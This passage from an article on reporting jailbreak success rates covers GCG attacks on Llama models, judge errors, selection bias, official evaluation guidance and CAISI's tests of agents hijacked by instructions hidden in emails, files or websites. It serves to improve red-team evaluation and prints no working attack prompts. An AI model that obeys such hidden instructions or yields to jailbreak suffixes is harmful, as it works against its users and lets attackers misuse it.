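Their evidence on implementation details is more mixed. They ran GCG, the attack that searches for a string to add to the request, against Llama 2 7B on 100 requests. The ASR after 250 steps was 91% when they accounted for an invisible space at the start of the model's replies, and 63% when they ignored it. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 28 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, five reasonable set-ups that all included a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) gave ASRs from 71% to 85%. But chance alone would typically spread the ASRs of five equally good set-ups over about ten points if each were tested on its own 100 requests. Using the same requests for all five should reduce that spread, but readers can't tell by how much without the outcome for each request. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the ASR to 47%, which is clearly a real effect.

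Researchers who compared two popular judges on more than five million responses found that the ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They therefore suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check about 100 judgments by hand. A check of that size would reveal a badly broken judge, but it is too small for a study with many attempts, because a judge that produces no false positives on 100 harmless responses could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

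#### The case against stricter rules

Beyer and colleagues also set out the opposing view. Small lists of requests make research quicker and keep it open to teams with little computing power. When an attack has a large effect, 50 requests are enough to show that it works. For ordinary benchmarks, 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate a model's score on more than 15,000. No judge will settle every ambiguous sentence, and researchers keep improving existing judges. Machine learning has also advanced quickly in areas with poor metrics, such as image generation, so perhaps imperfect measurement does less harm than its critics think.

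A small sample is enough to show a large effect, such as an attack that succeeds on 40 of 50 requests when the plain versions succeed on only five. However, luck inflates the best result from many configurations more when the list of requests is short, so a small study has more reason than a large one to report the configurations it tried. A field can find better attacks and defences over several years even if many of its individual percentages are wrong, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may have to rely on one of those percentages.

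### Official guidance

Governments have so far written more about ordinary benchmarks than about attacks. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests and asked for comments by the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results.

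That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that builds on the draft, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide represents ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Under the guide, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. They should keep full logs of the tests and of the judge's decisions, check the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and state how they combine several attempts into one score. They should also tune on one set of data and report results on another.

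These rules would deal with most of the selection problems in jailbreak papers, but the guide explicitly leaves adversarial testing out of its scope. Its suggested split, with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, would also need changing. With 100 requests, the final test would have 20 to 30, and a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 18 to 22 points. The guide calls the split a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

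Canada's innovation department (ISED), a member of the same network, proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. The three research proposals don't include conflicts of interest, although companies that test their own models or sell defences have a reason to prefer certain numbers. ISED does not specifically ask for the number of configurations tried.

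CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* follows some of these practices. It tests attacks that hide instructions in an email, file or website so that an AI agent working for somebody else will carry them out. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks using a random subset of tasks, then measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. CAISI doesn't say how many new attacks it tried, or whether it identified the strongest from the held-out results, but luck could not explain most of a 70-point difference.

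In a second test, CAISI repeated the attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It also gave the rate for each task, because averaging gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. CAISI does not explain how it chose the five tasks. With so few, replacing one that always succeeds with one that never does would lower the average by 20 percentage points.

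The proposals complement each other:

| Source of distortion | Chouldechova and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Beyer and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests chosen badly or after results | Check that requests are harmful | Not covered | Use the full list or a fixed subset | Document how items were divided |
| Configurations left out | Not explicitly covered | Report every one tested | Show success against effort | Record those tried and discarded |
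| Choosing and measuring on the same data | Not covered | Not covered | Mentioned briefly | Keep the data separate |
| Unequal numbers of attempts | Match the estimands and repeat the plain request | Not covered | Match effort or success | State how attempts are combined |
| Judge errors | Report by model and attack | Not covered | Use several judges and human checks | Check against human verdicts |

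### A minimum report

A report needs ten items to cover all of these problems: the claim and its estimand, the requests, the configurations, the rule for choosing among them, the number of attempts, a plain-request baseline, the judge's errors, the mean and spread, an interval, and logs. Most take a sentence or two, but the interval and the logs need more explanation.

The interval should treat requests, not responses, as the unit. Suppose a team sends 200 requests ten times each and 17% of the responses are harmful. If it treats the 2,000 responses as independent, its margin of error is 1.6 points. But ten responses to one request tend to be similar. If all ten always agreed, the team would have only 200 observations, and the margin would be 5.2 points. The easiest solution is to calculate one rate per request and base the interval on how much those rates vary. NIST statisticians recommend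 a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each item, and they report that it measured uncertainty more efficiently on 22 models and three benchmarks.

The logs should have one row per attempt, with codes identifying the request, configuration and attempt, along with the judge's verdict, any human verdict, and the reason for any exclusion. Readers can then recompute every rate in the paper and calculate others the team didn't think of, such as the share of requests for which at least one of two particular configurations succeeded.

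### An 80% headline filled in

In this invented example, a team announces that its new attack has an 80% success rate on a well-known model. The table compares the team's original paper with a full report of the same project, for which it added a held-out test and a baseline.

| Item | Original paper | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | "80% success" | Chance that ten attempts with one fixed configuration produce a harmful answer to a random, clearly harmful request from a public list |
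| Requests and exclusions | 50 requests | Annotators removed 60 of the 400 listed requests as not clearly harmful before any test. The team drew 60 of the rest at random for development and another 200 for the held-out set. The original paper had dropped ten development requests on which the attack timed out |
| Configurations tried | One | 20, including eight the team had abandoned, all run on the 60 development requests |
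| How the team chose the headline configuration | Not stated | Highest ASR on the development requests |
| Attempts per request | Not stated | Ten |
| Plain-request baseline | None | The 200 held-out requests, ten attempts each |
| Judge and its errors | Named | Flags about 2% of harmless responses. Human readers checked all flagged responses in the held-out test and found no harmful ones among 300 that it had passed |
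| Mean and spread on the development requests | None | Mean 45%, standard deviation 12 points, range 25% to 67%, according to the judge |
| 95% interval | None | 43% to 57% for the chosen configuration |
| Logs | None | 16,000 outcomes in a public table, with the text available on application |

The headline falls in three steps, and the baseline then shows how much of the remainder the attack can claim:

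| Measurement, with ten attempts per request | Requests broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original headline | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Time-outs counted as failures | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| Same configuration on held-out requests | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| After human readers removed false alarms | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Plain request, also checked by human readers | 64 of 200 | 32% |

The fall from 67% to 60% is about what the winner's curse would produce with 20 configurations that vary this much. The attack adds 18 points to the plain request's success rate. If the attack succeeded on 48 requests where the plain version failed, and failed on 12 where the plain version succeeded, the 95% interval for that difference is 11 to 25 points. With a single attempt, the confirmed rates are 17% for the attack and 8% for the plain request.

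The attack works, but it breaks fewer harmful requests than the four in five first suggested. Its best known setting breaks about half of them in ten tries, while asking plainly ten times breaks about a third. A typical setting may add nothing, since the judge flagged 46% of the plain held-out requests before the human check, almost the same as the 45% average over the 20 configurations.

A defender might draw a more worrying conclusion from the same logs. Suppose human readers also check the flagged development responses and confirm that, for 47 of the 60 requests (78%), at least one of the 20 configurations succeeded. An attacker willing to make 200 attempts per request could then do about as well as the original headline suggested. The human check is essential because the judge's false alarms add up over 200 responses per request. The original 80% is close to this rate, but the paper gave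 no grounds for reading it as the success rate over 200 attempts.

### The costs of fuller reporting

The invented team had already generated 12,000 responses to choose its configuration. The held-out test and the baseline added 4,000, a third more. Human readers had to check about 900 responses from those two runs, which would take about 30 hours at two minutes each, and somewhat longer with the check on the union. Publishing the existing results from the other 19 configurations took almost no extra work.

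Some attacks take far more compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its default settings runs the target model 256,000 times for each request. With 20 configurations and 60 requests, that comes to about 307 million runs. A team using such an attack could test a random sample of configurations, or use fewer requests for development, and say so. Beyer and colleagues also point out that using a subset of requests can create more work for other teams. When each paper uses its own subset, the next team has to rerun every older attack before it can compare them. A public table of outcomes would spare that team some of the reruns, provided that the team used the same requests, model version and judge.

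An exploratory red teamer who improvises for a week, changing the prompt after every reply, has no clear list of configurations and would waste time trying to build one. The full report should be required only when the team publishes a rate or compares two systems. An exploratory finding needs only a reproduced failure and a rough count of the prompts sent. If the finding looks important, the team can keep the prompt unchanged and measure its success rate on new requests.

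#### Publishing usable attacks

Complete logs of a successful jailbreak contain the prompts that work and the harmful answers. ISED warns that publishing everything could give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the tested models. It suggests three levels of access: a general description for the public, more sensitive details for trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and full findings for the developer who has to fix the problem.

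A table of coded outcomes suits the public level because it includes no prompts or answers. Readers can use it to check the mean, the best rate, the union, the effect of more attempts and the intervals. They can't use it to check whether the requests were harmful or the judge was right, because that requires the text. Authorised reviewers could read a random sample of the logs and publish their own error counts, which would be more useful than a statement that they had reviewed the logs.

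Controlled access only partly solves the problem, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. A developer making that decision may turn away its sharpest critics, while a public body's reviews may take months. Most readers would still depend on a very small number of reviewers, as they do with the attacks that MLCommons withholds.

### What outsiders can check

Some of the ten items are easy to verify. Anyone with the outcome table can check that the number of rows equals configurations times requests times attempts. If the requests came from a public list and the team names the ones it used, readers can see which were left out and judge whether those used are harmful.

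Checking other items requires a new experiment. An outsider who has the chosen configuration and the same model can run it on 100 new requests. In the invented study, the confirmed rate should be 50%, give or take ten points, which would rule out 80%. This test works even if the team wasn't honest about its search, but it requires access to the same model, and companies change or withdraw their commercial models. The International Network notes that a provider's systems can return different answers to the same prompt even with sampling turned off.

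Readers mostly have to trust a team's count of abandoned configurations, because the team can delete a failed run without leaving a visible gap in the results. Nobody can prove from a finished paper that the team didn't look at the held-out results before choosing a configuration. Preregistration helps. The International Network uses a demanding version, in which evaluators draft, review and approve both the experiments and the layout of the results before they start work with the model. But a plan can't reveal tests that the team ran privately before writing it.

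An independent party could close part of that gap by running the final test itself. The team would hand over one frozen configuration, and the tester would choose the requests, run them once and publish the result whatever it was. Readers would then need to trust the tester instead of the team, and they still wouldn't know how many configurations the team tried before the one it submitted. That number would no longer matter for the final rate, but it would matter to anyone who wants to know how hard the attack was to find.
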